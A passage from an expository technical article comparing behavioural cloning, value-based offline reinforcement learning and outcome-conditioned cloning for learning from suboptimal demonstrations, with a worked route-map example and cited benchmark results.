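# Learning good behaviour from suboptimal trajectories: optimality objectives compared with generalisation

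## Suboptimal data and the ways a learner can do better than it

Imitation learning and offline reinforcement learning are branches of machine learning that train a decision-making system on records of past behaviour, such as a person steering a robot arm by remote control, the moves of online chess games, or the treatment histories of patients. These records rarely show the best possible behaviour, because people hesitate, drop things and take longer routes than necessary. The goal is usually a system that acts better than the people or programs that produced the records.

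There are two broad ways to learn good behaviour from suboptimal data. Some methods put the goal into the training objective, so the learner estimates how much reward each action leads to and prefers the action with the highest estimate. Others train an ordinary predictor of recorded actions and rely on it to generalise, perhaps with a hint about which records were good. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) noted in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?* that experiments comparing the two had reached mixed conclusions. The results are mixed partly because "doing better than the data" can mean several things.

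### The decision problem

Both approaches use the same formal setting, the Markov decision process. At each time step $t$ the system is in a state $s_t$ (the position of the arm and the objects, say) and takes an action $a_t$. It receives a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$ and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. One run of a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states, actions and rewards from a single attempt, and the return is the sum of the rewards along it. The aim is a policy with the highest expected return,

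$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^t\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where $\tau$ is a trajectory, $H$ is the horizon (the number of steps) and $\gamma$ is an optional discount that makes later rewards count for less.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner tries actions and observes what happens. In the offline problem, as Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) define it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the learner must find the best policy it can from a fixed dataset, without further trials. The data come from a behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$, which may be unknown and may be a mixture of many people's behaviour.

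A policy can only outperform the behaviour in its data by acting differently, so the learner has to estimate the consequences of actions it cannot test. Supervised learning normally assumes that test cases resemble training cases, and a policy that improves on the data breaks this assumption. Levine and colleagues also acknowledge that if no recorded transition comes near the high-reward states, there may be no way to discover them.

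### Behavioural cloning

The simplest method ignores rewards altogether. Behavioural cloning is supervised learning that predicts the recorded action from the state. In its usual form it picks the policy under which the recorded actions are most probable:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log\pi(a^i_h\mid s^i_h),$$

with $i$ running over the $n$ trajectories and $h$ over their steps. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, point out that the same objective underlies language models that predict text one token at a time. Their analysis lets the demonstrator be any policy at all, good or bad, and the formula shows why it can: no term in it refers to quality.

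With a small number of states the solution is just counting. The clone takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $n(s,a)/n(s)$, the share of recorded visits to $s$ on which the demonstrator took $a$. If demonstrators turned the wrong way on 30% of visits, so will the clone, and more data makes the copy of the mistake more exact. Kumar and colleagues put this into a bound. For tasks whose total return is at most 1, the clone's shortfall from the optimal policy is at most about

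$$\frac{(C^*-1)H}{2}+\frac{|\mathcal S|H}{N},$$

where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states and $N$ the number of recorded transitions. $C^*$ measures coverage: it is the smallest number such that the optimal policy visits no state–action pair more than $C^*$ times as often as the data do. It equals 1 when the optimal policy itself produced the data. Collecting more records shrinks the second term and leaves the first where it was.

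Cloning also suffers from compounding errors, even with a perfect demonstrator. Suppose the clone errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the states the demonstrator visits. Over $H$ steps, the chance of at least one error is roughly $H\epsilon$. After an error, the clone may be in a state that the data do not contain, where $\epsilon$ no longer applies, and it may keep erring for all the remaining steps. The expected number of errors can therefore grow as $H^2\epsilon$. If an expert labels the right action on states the learner reaches, the bound falls to $H\epsilon$.

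Foster and colleagues later showed that the quadratic growth is avoidable when the demonstrator is deterministic, the model class contains the demonstrator's policy, and one set of parameters serves all time steps. The shortfall is then proportional to $R\log|\Pi|/n$, where $R$ is the largest possible return and $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies, with no separate factor of $H$. If the demonstrator acts partly at random, the shortfall in general shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$, so even faithful imitation can need many more demonstrations.

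Errors can compound especially badly when actions are continuous, as motor commands are. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a smooth, deterministic imitator can suffer errors that grow exponentially with the horizon, even in a system where disturbances die away by themselves. The result depends on the form of the policy and holds for any training algorithm, including offline reinforcement learning. In the paper's simulations, diffusion policies, which generate actions by removing noise in stages, did better, and committing to several actions at a time helped further. The paper also proves that cloning avoids the problem if the demonstrations are spread widely enough. Compounding errors are therefore not just a defect of cloning, and a reward-based objective does not automatically prevent them.

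### What "suboptimal" covers

Random noise is the mildest defect, because the demonstrator intends the right action and the errors don't consistently favour any wrong one. Systematic mistakes are worse, because the demonstrator repeats the same wrong action in the same state, and a method that picks the most frequent action will pick the mistake. A detour reaches the goal by a route that is too long, often without any single action that looks wrong.

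Retries are harder to classify because they mix good and bad examples. When a person guiding a robot arm misses the grasp, backs off and tries again, the miss is a bad example, but the robot will need the recovery when it misses too. Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, marked the moment at which each correction began and trained a model to score states near that moment lower than states shortly before or after. They then weighted each short stretch of recorded actions by the rise in score across it, and cloned the weighted data. On four real-robot tasks, with 20 trials each, the average success rate was 41% for plain cloning, 63% with weights from a model that assumed steady progress, and 80% with the retry-aware weights. The exact figures are imprecise with so few trials, but the retry-aware version did best on every task.

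Quality varies within a single demonstration, and *LOPAL* (2026) points out that a single rating for a whole demonstration doesn't show which parts are good. Quality also varies between demonstrators. Large datasets mix demonstrations from experts and novices, and *Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies undirected play, failed attempts and runs of earlier policies as other sources of easily collected data.

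Some suboptimality is useful. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) reports that in the noisy robot datasets of a standard benchmark, more exploration noise makes the behaviour worse but widens the range of states and actions recorded. In 2022 Kumar and colleagues tested the effect of noisy data on three simulated grasping tasks. Cloning clean expert data succeeded 15% to 33% of the time. A value-based method, which estimates the return each action leads to, succeeded 24% to 52% of the time on the expert data and 86% to 92% on an equal amount of noisy data. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) reported a related effect in scheduling problems, where a dataset of high-quality schedules covered only a narrow region. If the data doesn't include a better alternative, a cautious value-based learner has no evidence for rating it highly.

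### A small route example

Suppose a dataset holds three trips on a road map:

- A to B to C, return 0
- D to B to E, return 1
- A to F, return 0.6

All the reward comes on the last step, there is no discount, and C, E and F are terminal states. The task is to choose a route from A.

The best policy goes from A to B to E and earns 1. No recorded trip takes this whole route, but both of its roads are in the data.

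Plain cloning counts. Of the two trips that left A, one went to B and one to F, so the clone takes each road half the time. Of the two trips through B, one went on to C and one to E, so the clone again splits evenly. Its expected return is

$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac12\cdot 0+\tfrac12\cdot 1\right)+\tfrac12\cdot 0.6=0.55.$$

Copying the best recorded trip from A means driving to F, which scores 0.6. Cloning scores slightly less, but more than the 0.3 average of the two recorded trips from A. It beats the average because the clone pools the choices that travellers from A and from D made at B, and so sometimes reaches E.

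### Four ways of exceeding the data

**Selecting the better parts.** The learner keeps or emphasises what went well. On the map this yields 0.6, since A to F is the best complete trip available from A. The parts can be smaller than whole trajectories, as the retry experiment shows, and they don't have to be stretches of time. In *Ambient Diffusion Policy*, Wei, Pfaff and colleagues (2026) observe that a non-expert often follows the same plan as an expert but executes it less precisely. A diffusion policy settles the overall path at the noisy early stages of generation and the fine movement at the late ones, so they trained on sloppy demonstrations only at the stages where these agreed with good ones. This let the policy learn from plans that would have been lost if the sloppy demonstrations had been discarded. On a large mixed robot collection, the method beat ordinary training on the down-weighted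 mixture by up to 33%.

Selection can also happen without any quality label. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, trained language models on facts about a fictional world, written by simulated experts who each knew only a small part of it. With enough experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew 1% of the facts. The condition was that experts wrote mostly about what they knew. For two experts $a$ and $b$ they prove that the model can beat both only if

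$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(a)-r_x(b))\,(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x))\big]>0,$$

where $r_x$ is an expert's expected reward on question $x$ and $g$ is the share of the data on $x$ that the expert supplied. In words, the expert who is better on a question must tend to be the one who supplied more of the answers to it.

**Averaging out noise.** If a demonstrator picks the right action with probability 0.7 and each of three wrong ones with probability 0.1, a clone that samples from these probabilities errs 30% of the time, while one that always takes the most probable action never errs. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that, when many experts answer the same single-step questions, a clone must favour the most probable answers to outperform the best expert. A perfect clone that doesn't do this reproduces the average of the experts, so its expected reward is the average of theirs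 and cannot exceed the best. Sampling at low temperature, which concentrates probability on the likeliest answer, turns the average into a majority vote.

They tested this on chess. Models trained only on games between players rated up to 1000, or up to 1300, played at about 1500 when the temperature was close to zero. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than they did, which they attribute to less diverse data. Voting removes errors that differ between demonstrators but reinforces the ones they share. It doesn't help on the map, because the vote is tied at A and at B. If most travellers through B had gone to C, the vote would send everyone to the stop worth 0.

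In **stitching**, the learner combines parts of different trajectories into behaviour that no single trajectory shows. Here, it joins the first road of one trip to the last road of another, for a return of 1. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* explains that stitching is attractive for long tasks because a dataset of practical size is unlikely to contain one flawless trajectory, and much more likely to contain the good steps spread across many.

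**Extrapolating** means doing something that no recorded part contains, such as taking a road from A straight to E that nobody drove, because similar roads elsewhere turned out well. The data cannot confirm the guess. Some cases are borderline between extrapolating and stitching. Abreu and colleagues asked their model questions that required one fact from each of two experts, so no single expert could have answered them. Accuracy was 34%, against 20% for guessing from which names tend to occur together. When the model wrote down the intermediate fact first, accuracy rose above 60%. They note that this changes the task, since each written step is now a question that some expert could answer. Their framework does not cover discovering skills that no source had, which is extrapolation in the full sense.

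### Explicit optimality and generalisation

A method has explicit optimality when its training objective contains a maximum over actions, or an optimality equation that defines an action's value in terms of the best action available after it. Generalisation is how a trained model behaves on inputs, or combinations of inputs, that were not in its training data. Most methods use both, although the two are often presented as rivals.

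A learner needs estimates to take a maximum over, and in a large problem a neural network has to supply most of them for states it never saw. Kumar and colleagues' analysis assumes nothing about similarity between states, so offline reinforcement learning and cloning both act at random in an unrecorded state and do equally badly there. Stitching can also rely on generalisation. On the map, two trips meet at exactly the same junction, whereas in the scheduling work the learner could also join trajectories at states that its network represented as similar.

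Methods without an optimality equation usually introduce a preference for better outcomes in another way. Low-temperature sampling takes a maximum over predicted probability, which favours good actions only if they are common. The retry-aware method uses a learned score to weight recorded actions, but never to search for new ones. The benefit of taking a maximum depends on the set of options it covers. On the map, the maximum over recorded returns from A is 0.6, while the maximum over the roads out of B is 1.

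## Writing optimality into the objective: value-based offline learning

Value-based methods reach the return of 1 on the map by scoring single roads instead of whole trips. The score is the Q-value $Q(s,a)$, the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Under the best possible policy, Q-values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation,

$$Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\Big],$$

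where $s'$ is the next state. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the value of the best action that can follow it. Q-learning turns this equation into a training procedure. It starts from arbitrary estimates, computes the right-hand side for every recorded transition, moves the estimate on the left towards the result, and repeats. Each such update is a backup. Researchers call the procedure bootstrapping, or temporal-difference learning, because the target contains the learner's own estimate for the next state.

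Every estimate on the map starts at 0. The first pass sets $Q(B,E)=1$, $Q(B,C)=0$ and $Q(A,F)=0.6$, while $Q(A,B)$ stays at 0 because the estimates at B were still 0. On the second pass the best estimate at B is 1, so $Q(A,B)=0+\max(0,1)=1$. The learner now chooses B over F at A, and E over C at B. The value of 1 has moved from E to B and from B to A, although no trajectory links A to E.

This example shows most of the case for explicit optimality, since the learner knows only the roads the demonstrators took but uses rewards to choose among them. The data also don't need to include a trajectory that is right throughout. Suppose a task has 20 steps, a wrong action at any step costs a point without changing what comes next, and demonstrators choose correctly half the time. Only about one trajectory in a million is right throughout, yet the right action appears in about half the records of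 each step. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, argue more generally that a method that learns from the returns of whole trajectories can need exponentially more of them as tasks get longer, whereas backups need only the relevant transitions.

### Why the maximum is dangerous on fixed data

Suppose there is also a road from A to a stop called G. The road is worth 0, and nobody drove it. A neural network still produces an estimate for it, as it does for any state and action. If that estimate is 1.3, the maximum at A becomes 1.3, so the learner drives to G and earns nothing, which is worse than the clone's 0.55. The error also spreads, because the target for any state that leads to A is computed using the 1.3.

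This can happen even if the network's guesses are unbiased. If A had ten unrecorded roads, all worth 0, and the guesses had independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the largest guess would average about 0.77, because taking a maximum selects for overestimates. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner would drive to G once, see the 0 and correct its guess. Offline, more passes over the data don't help, because no recorded transition contains that action.

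In *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) measured this overestimation on three datasets from a simulated one-legged hopping robot by comparing the value each method predicted for its own policy with the return the policy actually earned. A common safeguard is to train two networks and use the lower estimate, but the predictions were still too high by between 3.7 million and 26 trillion. Even using the lowest estimate from twenty networks left errors in the thousands.

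### Restraining the maximum

One cure is to keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour. In a typical version the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\beta(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the dataset, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the constraint and the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two distributions differ. The solution is $\pi(a\mid s)\propto\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$. The road to G gets probability 0 whatever the network guesses, because $\pi_\beta$ never takes it. With $\alpha=0.1$, B gets about 55 times the probability of F.

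Fujimoto and Gu's 2021 variant for continuous actions is simpler. The policy maximises $\lambda Q(s,\pi(s))-(\pi(s)-a)^2$, where the second term penalises its squared distance from the recorded action $a$. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) still gives this kind of loss as a way to obtain a policy from learned values. But these constraints do not correct the value estimates themselves. In the hopper measurements, a policy-constraint method overestimated by 4 on one dataset but by about 1,400 on another that mixed several policies.

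**Conservative Q-learning** changes the estimates instead. It adds a penalty to the usual squared error:

$$\min_Q\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big],$$

where $y$ is the Bellman target and $\hat\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour policy as counted from the data. The log-sum term is a soft maximum, so minimising it lowers the highest estimates most. The term after it raises the estimates of recorded actions. At A, with estimates of 1 for B, 0.6 for F and 1.3 for G, the push on each road is its share of the soft maximum minus its share of the records. For G that is $0.45-0$, so its estimate falls. For B it is $0.33-0.5$ and for F $0.22-0.5$, so theirs rise. The squared error holds B and F near their targets, but nothing in the data holds up G, which keeps falling.

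Too much pessimism, however, prevents stitching. The penalty also applies at B, where one trip went to C and one to E, and it pulls those two estimates together. With $\alpha=1$, the estimate for the road to E settles at about 0.75 instead of 1, and the learner still finds the best route. With $\alpha$ above about 4, it settles below 0.6, and the learner at A drives to F.

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues prove, under certain conditions, that a large enough $\alpha$ keeps the policy's estimated value at or below its true value. On the hopper datasets the estimates were 7 to 43 points too low. They also prove that a closely related version of the penalty amounts to charging the policy, in each state, for

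$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right).$$

Conservative Q-learning gives a penalty of 1 to a policy that always takes an action the demonstrators took half the time. If they took it one time in ten, the penalty is 9. The method therefore also keeps the policy near the recorded behaviour, but only indirectly.

**Implicit Q-learning** never evaluates an unrecorded action during training. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, train a separate state value $V(s)$ with a lopsided squared error, called the expectile loss:

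$$L_V=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[\,|\kappa-\mathbb{1}(u<0)|\,u^2\,\big],\qquad u=Q(s,a)-V(s).$$

With $\kappa$ above 0.5, recorded actions that are better than $V(s)$ count for more than those that are worse, so $V(s)$ settles above the average. As $\kappa$ approaches 1, $V(s)$ approaches the value of the best recorded action. The Q-values then train towards $r+\gamma V(s')$, which contains no maximum. The last step clones the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with higher advantage.

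On the map, the two recorded roads at B are worth 0 and 1, and the loss is smallest when $V(B)=\kappa$. At $\kappa=0.5$, $V(B)$ is the average, 0.5, and the learner prefers F. Any $\kappa$ above 0.6 gives the best route. But an upper expectile approximates the maximum well only when the good action isn't too rare. If nine of every ten trips through B had gone to C, $\kappa=0.9$ would again give 0.5, and the learner would need a $\kappa$ above 0.93 to find the best route.

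Implicit Q-learning also depends heavily on generalisation. In a task with continuous states, the data usually contain each exact state once, with one action, so there are no other actions to take a maximum over. The network has to pool similar states to estimate the value of the best available action, and Kostrikov and colleagues say that their method relies on this.

Both methods remain in use. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) uses the expectile loss unchanged as the value-learning part of a newer generative policy. In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Oh (2026) address excessive pessimism in conservative methods. Their backups use several consecutive recorded rewards before relying on an estimate, which keeps the values closer to those of the behaviour policy. On D4RL, the standard collection of offline tasks, they report consistently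 better scores than methods with one-step backups.

### Where the repeated backups pay off

The clearest early evidence came from AntMaze, a group of D4RL tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot has to walk through a maze. The data for the medium and large mazes contain few or no near-optimal trips, so a good policy has to combine pieces. Kostrikov and colleagues reported these results, with scores out of 100 for the mazes and a sum over nine datasets for simulated running and hopping:

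| Method | Medium mazes | Large mazes | Locomotion total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning all the data | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 467 |
| Cloning the best tenth | 5 and 10 | 0 and 6 | 666 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 61 and 54 | 16 and 15 | 699 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 71 and 70 | 40 and 48 | 692 |

The locomotion data include many near-optimal trajectories, and copying the best tenth of them worked almost as well as the value-based methods. The value-based methods had a large advantage only where no complete trajectory was worth copying.

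A smaller experiment in the same paper isolates the effect of the backups. The dataset for a U-shaped maze held 1 optimal trajectory and 99 random ones. When the learner estimated only the value of the recorded behaviour, the values fell quickly with distance from the goal, because random trajectories rarely reach it, and the resulting policy was poor. With $\kappa=0.95$, the values closely matched the true optimal values.

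### What the theory guarantees

The theory behind pessimistic methods is stronger than for most of their competitors, but it assumes more too. The central result comes from *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In the form that Brandfonbrener and colleagues give, the shortfall from the optimal policy satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le O\!\left(H^2\sqrt{\frac{C\log(|\mathcal F||\Pi|/\delta)}{N}}+H^2\sqrt{C(\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2)}\right).$$

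Here $N$ is the size of the dataset, $\mathcal F$ is the set of value functions the learner can represent, and $\Pi$ is the set of policies it considers. The first term shrinks as $N$ grows, but the second remains and depends on how well three assumptions hold.

- **Coverage.** The coverage measure $C^*$ from the cloning bound is at most $C$.
- **Realizability.** For every policy $\pi$, some function in $\mathcal F$ satisfies that policy's own Bellman equation, up to an error $\varepsilon_1$.
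- **Bellman completeness.** Take any function in $\mathcal F$ and apply one backup to it. Some function in $\mathcal F$ must match the result, up to an error $\varepsilon_2$.

Pessimism makes the coverage assumption much milder. Without it, the data would have to cover every candidate policy, since overestimating any one of them could mislead the learner. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that a pessimistic learner can compete with any single policy the data cover, even if the optimal policy isn't among them. On the map, the data cover the route through B to E, so the learner can match it. The learner has no such guarantee for G, even if that road is excellent.

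Completeness is harder to defend. Each round of training fits the network to a backup of its current estimate, so if the network can't represent that backup, the round adds an error, even when the network could represent the final answer. A larger network may not fix this. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) points out that enlarging the set of functions the network can represent can violate the assumption more severely, because the set must also contain the backup of every added function. In ordinary supervised learning, which has no such requirement, adding functions can only improve the best available fit.

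The theory also cannot simply drop the assumption. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, proved that standard coverage and realizability are not enough for learning from a reasonable amount of data, and that stronger coverage or representation assumptions are necessary. In addition, nobody can run the algorithm behind the bound efficiently. The bound for the version that can run has a fifth root instead of a square root in its first term, so halving that term takes 32 times as much data rather than 4 times as much.

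### The 2022 comparison with cloning

Kumar and colleagues used a simpler setting, with a finite table of states, to ask in 2022 when these methods beat cloning. For a conservative learner they bound the shortfall by about

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^*|\mathcal S|H}{N}}+\frac{C^*|\mathcal S|H}{N}.$$

Unlike the cloning bound, this bound shrinks to zero as $N$ grows, for any finite $C^*$. With an imperfect demonstrator, the conservative learner therefore needs more data but suffers no permanent loss. With a perfect demonstrator, its advantage disappears because cloning already does about as well as any method could in the worst case.

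They explain the gains on nearly perfect data using critical states. A state is non-critical if many actions in it are almost as good as the best one, with Q-values within $\varepsilon/H$ of the best action's. For example, a robot arm far from an object can approach it in many ways, but it has to close its gripper correctly. In non-critical states, rewards let a learner settle quickly on any good-enough action, whereas a clone needs data to reproduce whichever one the demonstrator chose. They prove that a policy-constraint method can do at least as well as cloning if critical states take up at most a $1/H$ share of the time, about one step per attempt, and the data cover the relevant states and actions well.

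Their theory also helps explain why noisy data did so well in the grasping tasks. If the noisy data include enough of everything the optimal policy often does, the bound for the conservative learner grows with the square root of task length, while the bound for cloning an equal amount of expert data grows linearly. Conservative Q-learning on noisy data also clearly beat cloning on expert data across seven Atari games.

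The noise in these experiments was helpful, though, because it came from imperfect versions of competent policies, so the data contained both the good route and what happens near it. On expert grasping data, conservative Q-learning without tuning succeeded only 12% to 23% of the time, on average slightly worse than cloning. It pulled ahead only after the network's regularisation was adjusted based on how its value estimates behaved in training. Even with tuning, cloning did better on expert data for a door-opening task with a robot hand, 86% to 79%. The result is good evidence that value-based learning can turn noise into an advantage, but much weaker evidence that it will do so on whatever data are available.

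### Success with the wrong rewards

A high score is not enough to show that a value-based method has maximised the reward it was trained on. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced every reward in a dataset with zero, a random number or its own negative, and trained about 16,000 policies with five offline algorithms. On many datasets the policies still performed well. In the hopper task, where the robot should move forward quickly without falling, policies trained on wrong rewards often beat both the behaviour-cloned policy and the recorded behaviour. A few also beat policies trained on the true reward.

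The explanation combines pessimism with the way people collect data. A sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves a constrained problem,

$$\max_\pi\;V^\pi_{\tilde r}\quad\text{subject to}\quad V^\pi_{c}\le 0,$$

where $\tilde r$ is the reward label, right or wrong, and the cost $c(s,a)$ is 1 for any state and action missing from the data and 0 otherwise. The policy has to stay on recorded ground for the long term. When the hopper falls, the recording ends, so the longest recordings are also the ones in which it hopped well. A policy that merely avoids running off the end of the data has to keep hopping.

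The rewards mattered again where the data lacked this bias, as with the simulated cheetah, whose recordings all last 1,000 steps whether good or bad. Except on data recorded by an expert, agents trained there with wrong rewards in most cases performed at best about as well as the clone. When a dataset mixed many policies, an agent could stay close to the data in many ways and needed the true reward to choose among them. The two popular methods were also less robust than algorithms with provable pessimism. Implicit Q-learning coped with some wrong rewards, but conservative Q-learning failed almost completely on the walking robot's data.

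If the rewards on the route map were zero, the learner would value B and F equally, because every recorded trip ends at a terminal stop.

The finding makes a good benchmark score weaker evidence of successful reward maximisation. The backups still contribute, because staying within the data means avoiding actions that look normal now but lead outside it many steps later, which a clone doesn't do. In these cases the backups spread information about where the data end, and that information happened to agree with the real goal. If good and bad attempts were recorded at equal length, the same pessimism wouldn't help, and if the bad ones ran longer, it would push the wrong way. Li and colleagues recommend training with wrong rewards as a routine control, to measure how much of a score the reward accounts for.

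### Choosing how much to optimise

Being pessimistic in effect means trusting the recorded behaviour, and the right amount of trust depends on who produced the data. *Optimality Inductive Biases and Agnostic Guidelines for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Blondé, Kalousis and Marchand-Maillet, 2021) defines an "optimality inductive bias" as the degree to which a method assumes that the behaviour policy is already optimal. The term is unrelated to the Bellman maximum. Cloning has the largest possible bias, followed by methods with an explicit penalty for leaving the data, and then by those that only weight recorded actions by their estimated advantage.

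They reimplemented nine methods with equal computing time and found none that was best on both expert and random data. They then added the penalty from conservative Q-learning to an advantage-weighted method. Across 15 combinations of task and data quality, the penalty improved performance on 3, towards the expert end, and significantly worsened it on the other 12. When they mixed random data into expert data in steps of 10%, the version with the penalty lost performance faster than the version without it. On two of the random datasets, the penalty didn't have its intended effect, and the network assigned higher values to random actions than to recorded ones.

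Users can also adjust the strength of the maximum, through $\kappa$. Kostrikov and colleagues set it to 0.9 for the mazes, where stitching is essential, and to 0.7 for locomotion. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that setting it too high cut implicit Q-learning's total return by 16.2%. Even with optimality written into the objective, users must therefore decide how far to trust the demonstrators and how hard to maximise. They would normally choose by trying several settings in the real task, but the offline problem rules this out.

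## Conditioning on the outcome and relying on generalisation

Outcome-conditioned cloning is behavioural cloning with an extra input, the outcome that followed each recorded action, such as the return or the place the trajectory reached. At test time the user enters a good outcome, and the network predicts what demonstrators did before reaching such an outcome. The method does not use the optimality equation, so it does not take a maximum over actions.

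Researchers long doubted that supervised learning could be used to learn from rewards. Supervised learning needs examples of the right action, but a reward only measures how good the chosen action was. In 2004 Barto and Dietterich concluded that there was in general no way to turn learning from rewards into supervised learning. Relabelling avoids this problem by treating each action as a correct example of how to get the outcome that followed. On the map, turning from B towards C is a correct example of how to earn 0, even though it was a bad way to earn 1.

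### Commands, goals and returns

The idea took its present form in Schmidhuber's *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (2019). His network predicts an action from a desired reward and the time allowed to obtain it, whereas a Q-function predicts reward from an action. Any two moments in a past trial supply a training example, since the log records the reward received between them, so a trial of 1,000 steps yields about half a million examples. He expected the network to extrapolate from these to commands such as "get even more reward within even less time".

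Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, built a working version. With few states and actions it reduces to counting:

$$B(a\mid s,d,h)=\frac{N_a(s,d,h)}{N(s,d,h)},$$

where $N$ counts the recorded segments that start in $s$, last $h$ steps and earn $d$, and $N_a$ counts those that also begin with action $a$. Counting gives no answer for a command that no segment matches, and in a continuous task that is nearly every command. They therefore train a network to fill the gaps. Their example is an agent that has hit a ball a few times and should infer that a higher speed takes a harder hit.

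Their agent also collected its own data. After each round of training, the algorithm commanded the agent to achieve returns between the average of its best episodes and one standard deviation above that average, then added the resulting episodes to the dataset. Episodes that missed the target were still correctly labelled, because each was recorded with the return it actually achieved. An offline learner can't collect new episodes to correct its extrapolations, so they have to be right the first time.

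Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, applied the same trick to places. A trajectory that misses its goal is still a successful demonstration of how to reach the state where it ended. From one trajectory $\tau$ of length $T$ they extract

$$\mathcal D_\tau=\{(s_t,\,a_t,\,g=s_{t+h},\,h):\ h>0,\ t+h\le T\}$$

and clone the action given the state, the goal $g$ and the remaining time $h$. Suppose actions have deterministic effects and the policy that collected the data could have taken any action anywhere. They prove that a policy within $\epsilon$ of the ideal solution in every state then falls short of the best possible by less than $\epsilon T$. "Best" here means being at the goal when time runs out. Arriving sooner earns nothing extra, so this objective does not penalise detours.

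The clearest account of where the improvement comes from is in *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (Kumar, Peng and Levine, 2019). They looked for the distribution of trajectories with the highest expected return $Z$ that stays within a fixed KL divergence of the data. The solution is $p^*(\tau,Z)\propto p_\beta(\tau,Z)\,e^{Z/\eta}$, where $p_\beta$ is the distribution in the data and $\eta$ depends on how far the solution may move. It splits into two parts:

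$$p^*(\tau\mid Z)=p_\beta(\tau\mid Z),\qquad p^*(Z)\propto p_\beta(Z)\,e^{Z/\eta}.$$

The first part is ordinary cloning conditioned on the return. The second shifts the requests towards higher returns, so all of the optimisation is in the choice of request. They acknowledged a significant gap between their results and the best reinforcement learning of the time.

### Training and use

Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021), in *RvS*, put these methods into a common form, which for a fixed dataset has four steps.

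1. For each recorded step, compute an outcome $z_t$ that followed it. This can be the sum of the remaining rewards or a state that the trajectory visited later.
2. Fit a policy to the recorded actions by maximising
$$\sum_{\tau\in\mathcal D}\sum_t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t,z_t).$$
3. At test time, enter a high return or a desired goal as $z$ and take the action the policy predicts.
4. If the request is a return, subtract each reward as it arrives. A request for 10 becomes a request for 7 after a reward of 3.

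No step compares two actions or evaluates an action that the demonstrators did not take.

### What the method learns with unlimited data

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the likelihood is highest when the network reproduces the true frequency of each action among records with the same state and outcome. Brandfonbrener and colleagues apply Bayes' rule to that frequency:

$$\pi(a\mid s,z)=P_\beta(a\mid s,z)=\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(z\mid s,a)}{P_\beta(z\mid s)}.$$

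The learned policy is the behaviour policy with each action reweighted by how likely the requested outcome was to follow it. At B on the map, half the trips took the road to E. That road always led to a return of 1, and half of all trips through B had a return of 1, so when the requested return is 1, the policy takes the road to E with probability $0.5\times 1/0.5=1$.

The policy-constraint methods also multiply $\pi_\beta$ by a factor, $e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$. But $Q(s,a)$ can be the expected return if the learner chooses well later on, whereas $P_\beta(z\mid s,a)$ is the probability of outcome $z$ if the demonstrators continue making their usual choices. If the requested outcome occurs in the data for a state, conditioning on it gives probability 0 to any action nobody took there, as the policy-constraint methods do.

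Relabelling the three trips gives five examples:

| State | Return that followed | Action |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | go to B |
| A | 0.6 | go to F |
| D | 1 | go to B |
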